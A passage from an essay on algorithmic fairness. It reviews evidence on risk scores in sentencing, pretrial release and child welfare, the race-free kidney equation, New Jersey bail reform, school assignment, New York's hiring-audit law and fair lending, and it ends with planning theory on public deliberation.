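Sentences for people convicted of sex offenses became shorter on average after the state adopted the tool, even though the guidelines used the score only to authorize longer sentences for them. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges who had wanted to be lenient but feared bad publicity, which is similar to Albright's explanation for Kentucky.

Virginia's judges also disagreed about whether to use the scores at all. *Judging Risk*, which combines sentencing data with a survey of the judges, reports that their use of the tool varied widely and that their attitudes to it were quite divided. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if every judge had complied. In their simulation, fewer people were incarcerated, but young defendants received longer sentences.

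### Judges who beat the algorithm

Making judges follow a score would sacrifice some mercy if they deviate from it because they value mercy, but it would mostly prevent mistakes if they deviate because they misjudge people. The study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang is the best attempt to distinguish these two reasons. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) covers a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. Judges detained 12% of the low-risk defendants recommended for release, and released 54% of the high-risk defendants recommended for detention.

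A judge who released more people than the algorithm recommended would probably see more missed court dates, but that might only mean the judge cared more about liberty. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 the algorithm rated safest would have missed court or been arrested. For those of the 80 who were in jail, they relied on differences between lenient and strict judges, as the New York studies did.

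On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more cases for every 1,000 people released. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The successful 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. In a survey about what else they considered, the successful judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic facts, including race.

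After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, the less successful judges also became more likely to jail the next low-risk defendants they saw, even though those defendants had no connection to the case. The more successful judges showed no such reaction.

Leniency toward young defendants explains much in Virginia but less here. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they looked at age groups separately. If judges had merely been accepting more risk to be lenient toward teenagers, the poor results should have mostly disappeared among defendants of the same age. The method does extrapolate to people whom no one released, and judges may have had private aims that don't match any category in the data. I don't expect either problem to account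 for overrides that are worse than random.

A city that stopped judges from overriding the algorithm would probably prevent some misconduct, but it would also lose the overrides of judges who do better than the algorithm. These judges would be hard to identify in advance because they resemble their colleagues in age, politics and experience, except that fewer of them have worked in law enforcement.

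### Allegheny County's child welfare tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in child welfare since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the home. The AFST gives the screener a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about everyone in the household but not on race. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, so the score can affect only decisions about other reports.

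Two groups of researchers have studied the tool's effect on racial gaps and reached conclusions that at first look contradictory. One concluded that the workers reduced the algorithm's disparities, while the other concluded that the algorithm reduced disparities in the workers' decisions.

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone.

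| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last row describes a system that the county never ran or planned to run. Its gap also depends on the cut-off used, which screens in every child in the high-risk category and would lead to many more investigations than workers actually ordered. With a stricter cut-off, at the level where the county's default rule applies, the same data imply a gap of 11.7 points. That is still wider than the workers' gap, so the conclusion holds.

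Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it. After the county sent them a corrected dataset, they found that the tool was 2 points less accurate, and they withdrew any claim about which was better. They also doubt that the comparison is fair to the workers, who don't think they should be predicting what the tool predicts.

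In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) used almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 to test whether the racial gap was smaller among workers with the tool than among workers without it. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to be screened in than reports involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. The racial gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, roughly half, but this estimate is only marginally significant.

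These findings are compatible because a tool acting alone can produce a wider gap than workers do, yet still narrow the workers' gap when they use it, provided they follow it in the right cases. The size of the improvement is less certain. In the first two rows of the table, the gap shrank by only 0.7 points, compared with 3.3 in the later study. This may be because Stapleton and colleagues counted children over a shorter period, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports over nearly a decade. The later study also found that the overall gap in screening fell sharply when the tool was introduced, then partly rebounded.

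Most of the lasting effect came from the "High Risk Protocol," which shows the screener a notice instead of a number when a score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under. Under the protocol, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. Among the highest-risk reports, the racial gap in screening fell by 6 points, or 65%, and stayed down.

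The gap narrowed partly because the county intervened more in white families. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) attributes the smaller disparity to an increase in white children whose cases were opened for services. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a similar pattern. The share of reports that workers screened out but that were followed by a child's removal from home within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. More investigations of white families are an improvement if they protected children who would otherwise have been hurt, but a parent who sees child welfare investigations mainly as a threat would not call them progress.

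Removal is an imperfect measure of the tool's performance because caseworkers and a court decide it, so a child they removed by mistake counts as a success for the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, since Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool and still work with the county. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) credits the smaller racial differences to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes".

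A randomized trial in Colorado avoids that last problem. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that giving workers access to a similar score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. This is nearly the opposite of the Allegheny result, where the change was among high-risk reports. The Colorado workers had no default rule to follow, so a score can evidently help without one. But only 4% of the children in that system were Black, so there are few cases to support a conclusion about race.

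Critics of the Allegheny tool object to choices that neither kind of comparison examines. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* audits the tool on the premise that its design choices can function as policy decisions. For example, the screener sees only the highest score of any child in the home. Reports about Black families tend to involve more children, and the highest of four scores is usually higher than the highest of two, so this choice probably raises the scores screeners see for Black families.

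Allegheny County still uses the tool, according to the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page on its website. Oregon built a tool inspired by it, but PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* reports that the state replaced that tool with a different screening method after a US senator raised concerns about racial bias, though officials said they had long been considering a change.

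### The kidney equation

The best evidence that a new formula can change people's lives comes from American medicine. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, using an equation that also includes age and sex. Until recently, the standard equations also included race. One of them, introduced in 2009, multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which made their kidneys look healthier.

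The multiplier mattered most to people who needed a transplant. Patients on the national list start to accrue waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or when they start dialysis, and waiting time is a major factor in who gets a kidney. The multiplier raised a Black patient's result from 20 to 23. That patient's unadjusted result had to fall to about 17 before waiting time could start without dialysis. If kidney function was falling by two points a year, that took another 16 months.

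In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organizations recommended a new equation without race, and in 2022 the national transplant network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates to list patients. This did not correct the late starting dates of people already on the list, so the network added a second rule. It gave hospitals a year from January 2023 to search their records for Black patients whom the old equations had delayed, tell them, and apply to have the lost time restored.

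The Associated Press's *A Biased Test Kept Thousands of Black People From Getting a Kidney Transplant* (2024) reports that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had gained credit for waiting time, two years on average, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. One recipient, Jazmin Evans, had joined the list in 2019, but her hospital told her that her waiting time should have begun in 2015. She got a kidney within weeks of the correction.

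Some of the 2,800 patients would have reached the top of the list anyway, so not all of their transplants can be attributed to the rule. The rule also didn't increase the supply of kidneys, so when one patient moves up, others wait longer. That is fair if the first patient should have been ahead all along. Only people on the list received credit, which excluded patients whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant and those who had died waiting.

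### Why the kidney rule worked

The most obvious difference from the court cases is that people agreed about the error. Race was a single term in an equation, and anyone could calculate how much it had changed a particular patient's result. But the moral case against the term was clearer than the statistical one. Inker, Eneanyi and colleagues (2021) developed the replacement in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* and checked both equations against direct measurements. The old one overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimates Black patients' function by 3.6 and overestimates other patients' by 3.9.

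The gap between the groups' errors therefore grew from about 3 points to more than 7. The old equation would have done better on a fairness metric that required equal errors. Kidney specialists adopted the new equation because they thought that race did not belong in the calculation and that delaying Black patients' care was the worse mistake. Judges in Virginia and the designers of its risk score never reached such agreement about young defendants.

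The transplant rule was also compulsory. Hospitals had to look for the patients by a deadline, and once the network accepted a new date, a computer used it every time it ranked candidates for a kidney, without an official having to approve it again. In Kentucky, by contrast, a judge decided in every case whether to follow the recommendation, and some judges followed it much more often than others.

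Two of the earlier studies suggest that this difference matters, because each compares stronger and weaker instructions within one place. Judges in Kentucky already had a risk score, but changed their decisions when a recommendation was added to it. In Allegheny County, the racial gap narrowed most for the highest-risk reports, where the default was to investigate. The Allegheny evidence is weaker, because those reports also started with a large gap and so had more room to improve.

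This doesn't mean officials should lose their discretion. In Virginia, following the score strictly would have meant longer sentences for young people, and in Allegheny County, basing decisions on the score alone would have more than doubled the racial gap. A binding rule applies the formula's flaws as well as its strengths to everyone it covers. The transplant network could reasonably require hospitals to follow its formula because it had first settled what the formula should do.

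Even there, some discretion remains. Doctors choose whom to refer, and surgeons can turn down a kidney on a patient's behalf. The organizations that distribute organs can also depart from the ranking, usually to avoid wasting an organ that many hospitals have refused. Two years of restored waiting time do not help a patient if the kidney goes to someone further down the list. The New York Times' *Organ Transplant System 'in Chaos' as Waiting Lists Are Ignored* (2025) found that the organizations had skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors the year before, several times the rate of a few years earlier.

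## Whether fixes leave the causes of disparity in place

The new kidney equation moved thousands of Black patients up the transplant list. It did not address the reasons Black Americans develop kidney failure more than three times as often as white Americans, and nobody had said it would. Critics who complain that fixes like this leave the causes of a disparity in place may mean only that the fixes do not address those causes (the weak claim), or also that they make deeper reform harder (the strong claim), for example because people come to think the problem is over.

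The strong claim gives a reason to oppose the fix, but someone who accepts only the weak claim can still want it, because an earlier transplant is worth having whatever caused the illness.

### Rittel and Webber's computerized office

Both claims come from Rittel and Webber's eighth property of wicked problems, that every wicked problem is a symptom of another problem. Unequal false positive rates may be a symptom of unequal arrest rates, which may be a symptom of how police patrol, or of poverty. This supports only the weak claim, because treating a symptom, as a painkiller does, doesn't usually make the disease harder to cure.

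Rittel and Webber suggested a mechanism for the strong claim in their example of an organization that computerizes an administrative process. The work becomes cheaper and easier, but the new system fits the existing structure so closely that changing the structure costs more. The people who control the information also gain power, which they can use to protect their own roles. In a welfare office, anyone who proposed to stop investigating most applicants would have to contend with a software contract, trained staff and a department that exists to run the system.

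Rittel and Webber offered no data for this. Their mechanism is plausible for software that an office has organized itself around. It is less plausible for a bias correction, which may change only a threshold in an existing system. Still, a correction could lead an office to keep a system it would otherwise have scrapped.

They also observed that people in an organization tend to see its problems at a level below their own. A police chief asked what is wrong with the police will probably request better hardware. By the same logic, a computer scientist asked about unfair detention will probably request a better model.

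### New Jersey's jails

New Jersey did much more than correct a risk score. In January 2017, the state nearly eliminated money bail, gave judges the Public Safety Assessment, let courts hold some defendants without bail, and set deadlines for trials. In 2012, nearly 40% of the people in its jails were there because they could not post bail, including 12% whose bail was $2,500 or less.

The New Jersey Judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature* counted 6,000 fewer people in jail on October 3, 2018 than on the same day in 2012. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New study of N.J. bail overhaul shows fewer people in jail* (2019) gives the drop as 40%. The new bail law may not account for the whole drop, since the comparison begins more than four years before it took effect. The share of released defendants charged with a new serious offense before their case ended rose slightly,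 from 12.7% in 2014 to 13.7% in 2017, but the Judiciary warns against giving small changes much weight because the 2014 records were poor.

New Jersey's bail reform apparently had little impact on racial disparity among people in jail, according to WHYY's *N.J. officials finally release data on bail reform. Their conclusion?* Black people made up 54% of the jail population in both 2012 and 2018, though they are about 15% of the state's residents.

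That is true of the percentage, but the percentage can stay the same while the number of people in jail falls. The number in jail on a given day depends on how many enter each day and how long they stay. If 20 Black and 15 white defendants enter every day and each stays 40 days, the jail holds 800 Black and 600 white people. If the court cuts every stay to 20 days, the jail holds 400 Black and 300 white people. The Black share is 57% both times, although 400 fewer Black people are in jail.

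Something like this happened in New Jersey, where about 3,000 fewer Black people were in jail in 2018 than in 2012. Between 2014 and 2017, the average time from arrest or charge to first release fell from 10.7 days to 5.0 for Black defendants and from 5.3 to 2.9 for white defendants, narrowing the gap from 5.4 days to 2.1.

The remaining disparity came largely from earlier stages. Readers can follow the Black share from one stage to the next in the New Jersey Judiciary's latest report, which covers 2022 to 2024.

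| Stage, 2020 to 2023 | Black share |
|---|---|
| State residents (2020 census) | 15% |
| Complaints charging someone with an offense | 44–45% |
| Complaints that send the defendant to jail, at least briefly | 52–54% |
| People in jail on one day each October | 57–60% |

By far the largest jump comes before any judge sees a risk score. Officials consult a preliminary score when deciding whether to jail someone or issue a summons, so the tool may contribute to the two smaller jumps. But even a perfectly even-handed tool could not undo the first jump. The table cannot show how much of that jump reflects differences in conduct and how much reflects policing.

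Anderson, Wasserman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a more careful evaluation, *Can Bail Reform Improve Racial Equity and Perceptions of Fairness*. They found that the reform helped both Black and white people, who were more likely to get a summons and left jail sooner. But it did not meaningfully reduce the disparities that had been large before the reform, the largest of which were in arrests and jail bookings. Former defendants in New Jersey told the researchers that ending money bail had made the system fairer, a perception that the racial percentages do not measure.

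The same risk tool had a similar effect in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports that detention fell at an equal rate for Black and white defendants, and that the tool does not appear to have reduced the existing disparity. As the tool's developer, Arnold Ventures had no obvious reason to understate its benefits.

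New Jersey's Black share rose to 60% in 2021, after the pandemic halted jury trials, and fell to 55.9% by 2024. It changed more in those years than between 2012 and 2018.

The weak claim holds in New Jersey, but it applies to institutional reform as well as to software. The state changed its bail law, court deadlines and judges' powers, as critics of narrow technical fixes recommend, but did not address the causes of unequal arrest rates. The reform did not explicitly aim to improve racial equity, and having 6,000 fewer people in jail is a large benefit whatever their race.

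### Matching students to schools

Many school districts use an algorithm to assign students to schools. It makes no predictions and bases assignments on each family's ranking of schools, each school's ranking of students and the number of seats.

In 2003, New York City began using a method called deferred acceptance to assign students to high schools. Before then, Gosciak and colleagues note, almost a third of students did not get a place at any school they had initially chosen. Under deferred acceptance, every student first applies to their top choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students then apply to their next choice, and a full school drops a student it had kept if it ranks a new applicant higher. The process ends when no rejected student has another school to try.

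Because no seat is final until the matching ends, a student rejected by one school still competes for the next on equal terms with students who listed it first. In theory, nobody gains by hiding their real preferences. *The New York City High School Match* (2005), by three economists who helped design the system, reports that the number of students who failed to get a school they had chosen fell from about 30,000 to about 3,000 in the first year.

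The algorithm solved the problem its designers had set themselves, but it could not end segregation, because selective schools ranked applicants on criteria such as grades and the algorithm applied those rankings. A child whose elementary school had prepared her badly would lose a seat at a selective school under any fair matching procedure. Gosciak and colleagues blame these selective screens in particular for the inequality that persists. A district can change the screens without changing the algorithm, as Brooklyn's District 15 did for its middle schools.

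San Francisco's school assignment algorithm did worse. The district adopted it in 2011, partly to integrate schools in a city with segregated neighborhoods. By 2018 the schools had become less diverse, many were more segregated than the neighborhoods around them, and the school board voted to redesign the system. To find out why, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions among other parents, and analyzed the applications of 4,594 children starting kindergarten in 2017 (*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, 2021).

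They concluded that the designers had assumed too much about families. In the model, parents know what they think of every school and report it honestly. In San Francisco, some parents did not have time to research dozens of schools, and a good school across the city was useless to a family who couldn't get their child there. Many parents also distrusted the system and tried to outwit it, even though honesty was supposed to be the best strategy.

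Free choice can produce segregated schools even when the matching algorithm works correctly. Suppose two schools have 50 seats each. Fifty richer families prefer the school on the hill, which has a better reputation, and 50 poorer families prefer the one near their homes because they have no car. The algorithm meets its goal by giving every child their first choice, but the schools are completely segregated. Robertson and colleagues cite the economist Zoë Hitzig, who argues that treating first choices as the ideal is itself a view about justice, though economists often present it as a neutral technical goal.

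The study explains the parents' frustration better than it explains the segregation. All 12 interviewed parents who gave their background came from households where someone had a college degree, and none identified as Black, so the interviews reveal least about the families who faced the greatest barriers. San Francisco's experience shows that the algorithm did not overcome segregation. But the decline in diversity comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the city's population was changing, so the study can't show how much of the decline the algorithm caused.

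### New York's law on hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was an early attempt to require bias audits. Since July 2023, employers who screen applicants with certain automated tools have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor reports each group's "impact ratio", its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

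Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might face a discrimination suit under other laws.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits. By early November 2024 they had found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, even though more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The law does not cover some of that software, and outsiders can't easily tell which. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that employers have so much latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools that a missing audit does not prove a violation.

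The audits that do exist can mislead when demographic data are missing. An audit might cover 1,000 men, of whom the tool selected 500, and 1,000 women, of whom it selected 450. The women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's, which is above the 0.8 guideline. But another 600 applicants did not state their sex. If 500 of them were women, of whom the tool selected 120, and 100 were men, of whom it selected 80, the true ratio is 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide violations of the guideline in this way.

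For tools that give scores, auditors report the share of each group above the median score. An employer with 1,000 applicants and five vacancies is unlikely to care who is above the median. The same share of men and women could score above the median while nearly everyone in the top 20 was a man, and the audit would not show it.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the city agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency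 had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them are also unlikely to complain.

The agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the law would still not require employers to change anything. An audit also would not explain why fewer women applied for a job, or whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. None of these reviews shows whether employers now hire more fairly than before. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees,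 which might provide some evidence about outcomes.

### How a fair loan can lower a credit score

The hiring law may have accomplished little, but some fixes that ignore the causes of a disparity can hurt the people they select. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can happen with bank loans. Most research on fairness metrics stops at the bank's decision, but this paper examines what happens to the applicant's credit score afterward.

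In their main example, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If the chance of repayment is *p*, the average change is:

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

This is positive only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Below that, a loan does the average borrower's credit more harm than good.

The bank has a different break-even point. If it loses $4 on a default for every $1 it earns on a repaid loan, it needs *p* to be at least 80%. It therefore rejects applicants between two-thirds and 80%, even though a loan would raise their scores on average. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend to these applicants does some good, but extending loans to applicants below two-thirds does not. The table shows this for 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group.

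| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Average score change per loan | Group's total change if the bank lends to this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | +52.5 | +525 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 | +675 |
| 50% | 30 | −37.5 | −450 |
| 30% | 40 | −82.5 | −3,750 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to the first 10 people in the group. Lending to the next 20 as well would be better for the group. But if the bank approves 60% of applicants from a richer group, statistical parity requires it to approve 60 people from this one, which leaves the group with lower scores than if the bank had lent to nobody. Because of those lower scores, the bank's next model will then rate the group as risky.

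Liu and colleagues proved that equalizing true positive rates can also help or harm, depending on how each group's scores are distributed. Their result is a reason to choose a fairness rule by its effects, though some people take it as an argument against such rules. A regulator who knew the repayment chances could tell the bank to stop after the second row.

The model counts only credit scores, but a borrower whose score falls may still have had a car to get to work for three years. It also treats the chances of repayment as fixed. If the people in the third row default mainly because they lose their jobs, and a payment holiday would raise their chance of repaying to 70%, then each loan would add 7.5 points to their scores on average instead of subtracting 37.5. Parity would then help the group under the same approval rule.

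### When a fix reaches a cause

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues later simulated such systems over many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020) and found that conclusions from a single step could fail in the long run. In their lending simulation, a bank that equalized true positive rates at every step did not equalize them over the whole period. Xueru Zhang and colleagues showed in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) that the same fairness rule can reduce or increase inequality, depending on how people's qualifications respond to the decisions.

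A rule that changes how decisions are made can remove a cause of disparity when the decisions themselves are a cause. In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury described such a case in hiring. Employers believe that members of one group are less qualified, so they are slower to promote them. Training then pays off less for that group, so fewer of its members train, and the employers' belief becomes true.

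Lily Hu and Yiling Chen applied this idea to algorithmic fairness in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018). In their model, employers must hire from each group in proportion to its size, but only for temporary entry-level jobs. Workers build reputations in these jobs and then compete for permanent jobs without the hiring rule. Under the model's assumptions, the two groups eventually reach the same outcomes.

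Coate and Loury had warned that a quota could leave the stereotype in place. If it makes employers promote members of the disadvantaged group too readily, those workers have less reason to train. These are all mathematical models, so they show what could happen, not how often it does. Still, they give a reason to check, for any fix, whether the decisions being corrected help sustain the disparity. Unequal hiring may well help sustain differences in training. Unequal risk scores at bail hearings seem less likely to be the main reason one neighborhood has more arrests than another, although time in jail can make people lose their jobs and so raise their later risk.

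### Wider access or better prediction

Some causes of disparity lie in people's surroundings, and scoring individuals may be the wrong way to address them. Wisconsin's public schools use an early warning system that predicts which students will fail to graduate, so that staff can help them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated nearly a decade of its results in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The system sorted students accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

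They also found that the state could target help about as efficiently with information about students' schools and districts as with individual scores, because so much of the difference in risk was between schools and districts. Applying a fairness metric to the individual scores would have done little for the students, who needed their schools to receive more help.

Perdomo, Unai Fischer-Abaigar and Christoph Kern turned this into a general comparison in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025). An agency with a limited budget can improve its model or expand its program. Their "prediction-access ratio" divides the benefit of a small increase in the program's capacity by the benefit of a small improvement in prediction.

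For example, an employment office can give intensive help to 500 people, and its model gives 200 of those places to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for a long time. A better model would raise that number to 220, while adding 100 places with the old model would raise it to 235. Adding places would therefore reach 35 more of these people, compared with 20 for the better model, so the office should add places unless they cost more than 1.75 times as much as the new model.

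In a study of German data on long-term unemployment, expanding access was usually a better investment than improving prediction when capacity was small. Better prediction was most valuable when the agency could barely identify the right people or could already identify them almost perfectly.

Wider access also makes some fairness disputes less important. If the office can help 2,000 people, fewer members of any group miss out because of the model's mistakes. But this reasoning works only for benefits. For a burden such as detention, the equivalent step is to detain fewer people, as New Jersey did.

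### Whether fixes delay deeper reform

Far less evidence supports the strong claim. Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that technology in social services distracts people from the failure of society's approach to poverty. Narayanan, who is sympathetic, thinks it is unclear whether the push for fairness in such areas makes things worse or merely fails to improve them.

Local Law 144 suggests one way a fix could make things worse. Gerchick and colleagues note that when the law took effect, some news reports described it as requiring companies to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The law does not require this, but a voter who read those reports might reasonably have thought the city had dealt with the problem.

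The best experimental evidence for this kind of false reassurance comes from climate policy. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked people whether they would support a carbon tax. Some could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy by default. People who had this option were less likely to support the tax, apparently because they hoped the nudge would solve the problem painlessly. The effect shrank when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve. A bias correction could similarly reduce support for bail reform, though survey answers may not predict how a legislature would vote.

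Researchers could run the equivalent experiment on fairness cheaply. They would tell randomly chosen people that a court's risk tool had passed a bias audit, tell others that it had failed or say nothing about an audit, and then ask everyone about money bail, pretrial detention and spending on housing. This would test the effect of reassurance but not Rittel and Webber's mechanism, which concerns how hard it is to change an organization. To test that, researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as deeper reform, then compare places that adopted a fix with similar places that did not over perhaps ten years.

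The comparison would be difficult because places do not adopt fixes at random. A county that corrects its risk tool may care more about fairness than its neighbors do, and so be more likely to reform bail anyway. Another county may correct its tool to avoid reforming bail. The first kind of county would make fixes look helpful and the second would make them look harmful, even if the fixes had no effect. A court order or state law that required only some counties to correct their tools would help solve this problem.

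The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Cook County, which includes Chicago, began using the Public Safety Assessment in 2015, and Illinois still abolished money bail in 2023. In California, the algorithm hindered reform. A 2018 law would have replaced money bail with risk assessments, but the bail industry forced a referendum, some civil rights groups opposed the law because they distrusted risk scores, and voters rejected it in 2020. Amsterdam, like Cook County, fits the strong claim poorly, because the city gave up its corrected welfare model and the old process continued without the reforms the Participation Council had wanted.

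### Exposure as a cause of reform

Defenders of bias audits reply that exposing a bias has sometimes started a reform that would not otherwise have happened. Narayanan considers this pressure a notable achievement of the algorithmic fairness movement. A county can deny for years that its officials are biased, but it has more trouble denying bias measured in its own software.

Medicine has the clearest sequence of events. In 2020 Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones published *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a list of medical formulas that adjusted for race. The following year, kidney organizations dropped the adjustment from their equation for kidney function, and researchers dropped it from a calculator that had given Black and Hispanic women lower odds of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended interpreting lung function tests without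 adjusting for race. Doctors had criticized some of these adjustments for years, and the protests after the murder of George Floyd made hospitals more willing to listen, so the list was not the only cause of the changes.

This is good evidence that one fix can lead to others and need not satisfy everyone, but weaker evidence about deeper reform, because all of these changes only altered formulas. Doctors now estimate a Black patient's kidney function without a multiplier, but the patient may still have had no regular doctor during the years when treatment could have prevented the damage.

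The effect of a bias audit may also depend on its result. ProPublica's findings gave critics of risk scores a reason to demand changes, while a hiring company can advertise a clean audit. The strong claim could therefore be true of the hiring company's audit but not of ProPublica's.

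## Whether public deliberation can settle disputes about fairness

A bias audit can expose a disparity, but someone still has to decide whether it is unfair and what to give up to reduce it. Planners faced the same difficulty in the 1960s, when many of them stopped believing that experts could choose for everyone. Some proposed that the people affected should debate such decisions in public, and Gosciak and colleagues recommend a version of this to data scientists. They think people who disagree about fairness can sometimes reach a decision they can all accept.

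### From expert plans to public argument

As an alternative to expert planning, Rittel and Webber proposed "an argumentative process" in which participants criticize each other's judgments and gradually form a picture of both the problem and its solution. In the mortgage example, tenants and lenders would argue about what makes a good borrower before anyone trained a model, and might change their minds after seeing what the first model did. Rittel and Webber thought people could only "re-solve" social problems over and over, so the argument would never quite end.

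Eight years earlier, in *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning* (1965), the American planner Paul Davidoff had criticized the custom of letting only the city's own agency draw up a plan, which left residents to choose between that plan and none. He wanted interest groups to produce rival plans, each group with its own planner, who would argue for its plan as a lawyer argues for a client and expose the bias in the others. He thought organizations of low-income families needed this help most. In lending, a tenants' group might hire its own data scientist to train a model on a different label and show a regulator both sets of results.

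Davidoff wrote that the right course of action is "always a matter of choice, never of fact". That goes too far, because cross-examination would be pointless if nobody could get the facts wrong. Frances Fox Piven, who studied poor people's movements, had a more practical objection. According to the editors of a reprint of Davidoff's article, she thought angry groups needed power rather than plans and would gain more by bargaining for themselves.

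Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. The ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. The table applies six of them to a bank choosing a cut-off for mortgages.

| Rung, from the bottom | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Puts tenants on a committee so that it can advertise their support |
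| Informing | Publishes the cut-off |
| Consultation | Asks tenants for their views, then decides alone |
| Placation | Gives tenants seats on a board that it can overrule |
| Partnership | Cannot change the cut-off unless the tenants agree |
| Citizen control | Lets the tenants set the cut-off |

Amsterdam's Participation Council was probably on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, where citizens can advise but officials decide, since the city dropped some of the model's inputs after the council objected but went ahead with the model.

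Other planners were more interested in how professionals behave once an argument has started. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön described how professionals handle cases that no theory fully covers. They frame the problem one way, see what goes wrong and frame it differently. Over a career they build a repertoire of such cases.

John Forester, a planning theorist at Cornell, thought Schön portrayed professionals as too solitary. Planners work among people who distrust each other, and Forester collected planners' accounts of their work to study how they do this. He called his approach critical pragmatism. It is pragmatist because it starts from what works in practice, and critical because planners are supposed to notice how power makes one side's framing of a problem seem more reasonable than another's.

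### Four recommendations for data scientists

Gosciak and colleagues draw four recommendations from this tradition. They take the first, "reflect-in-action", from Schön. A data scientist who followed it would treat any definition of fairness as something to test. She might equalize approval rates, run the model on last year's applications and find that many of the extra loans would go to people likely to lose their homes. She would then ask, without needing anyone's permission, whether approvals were the right thing to equalize.

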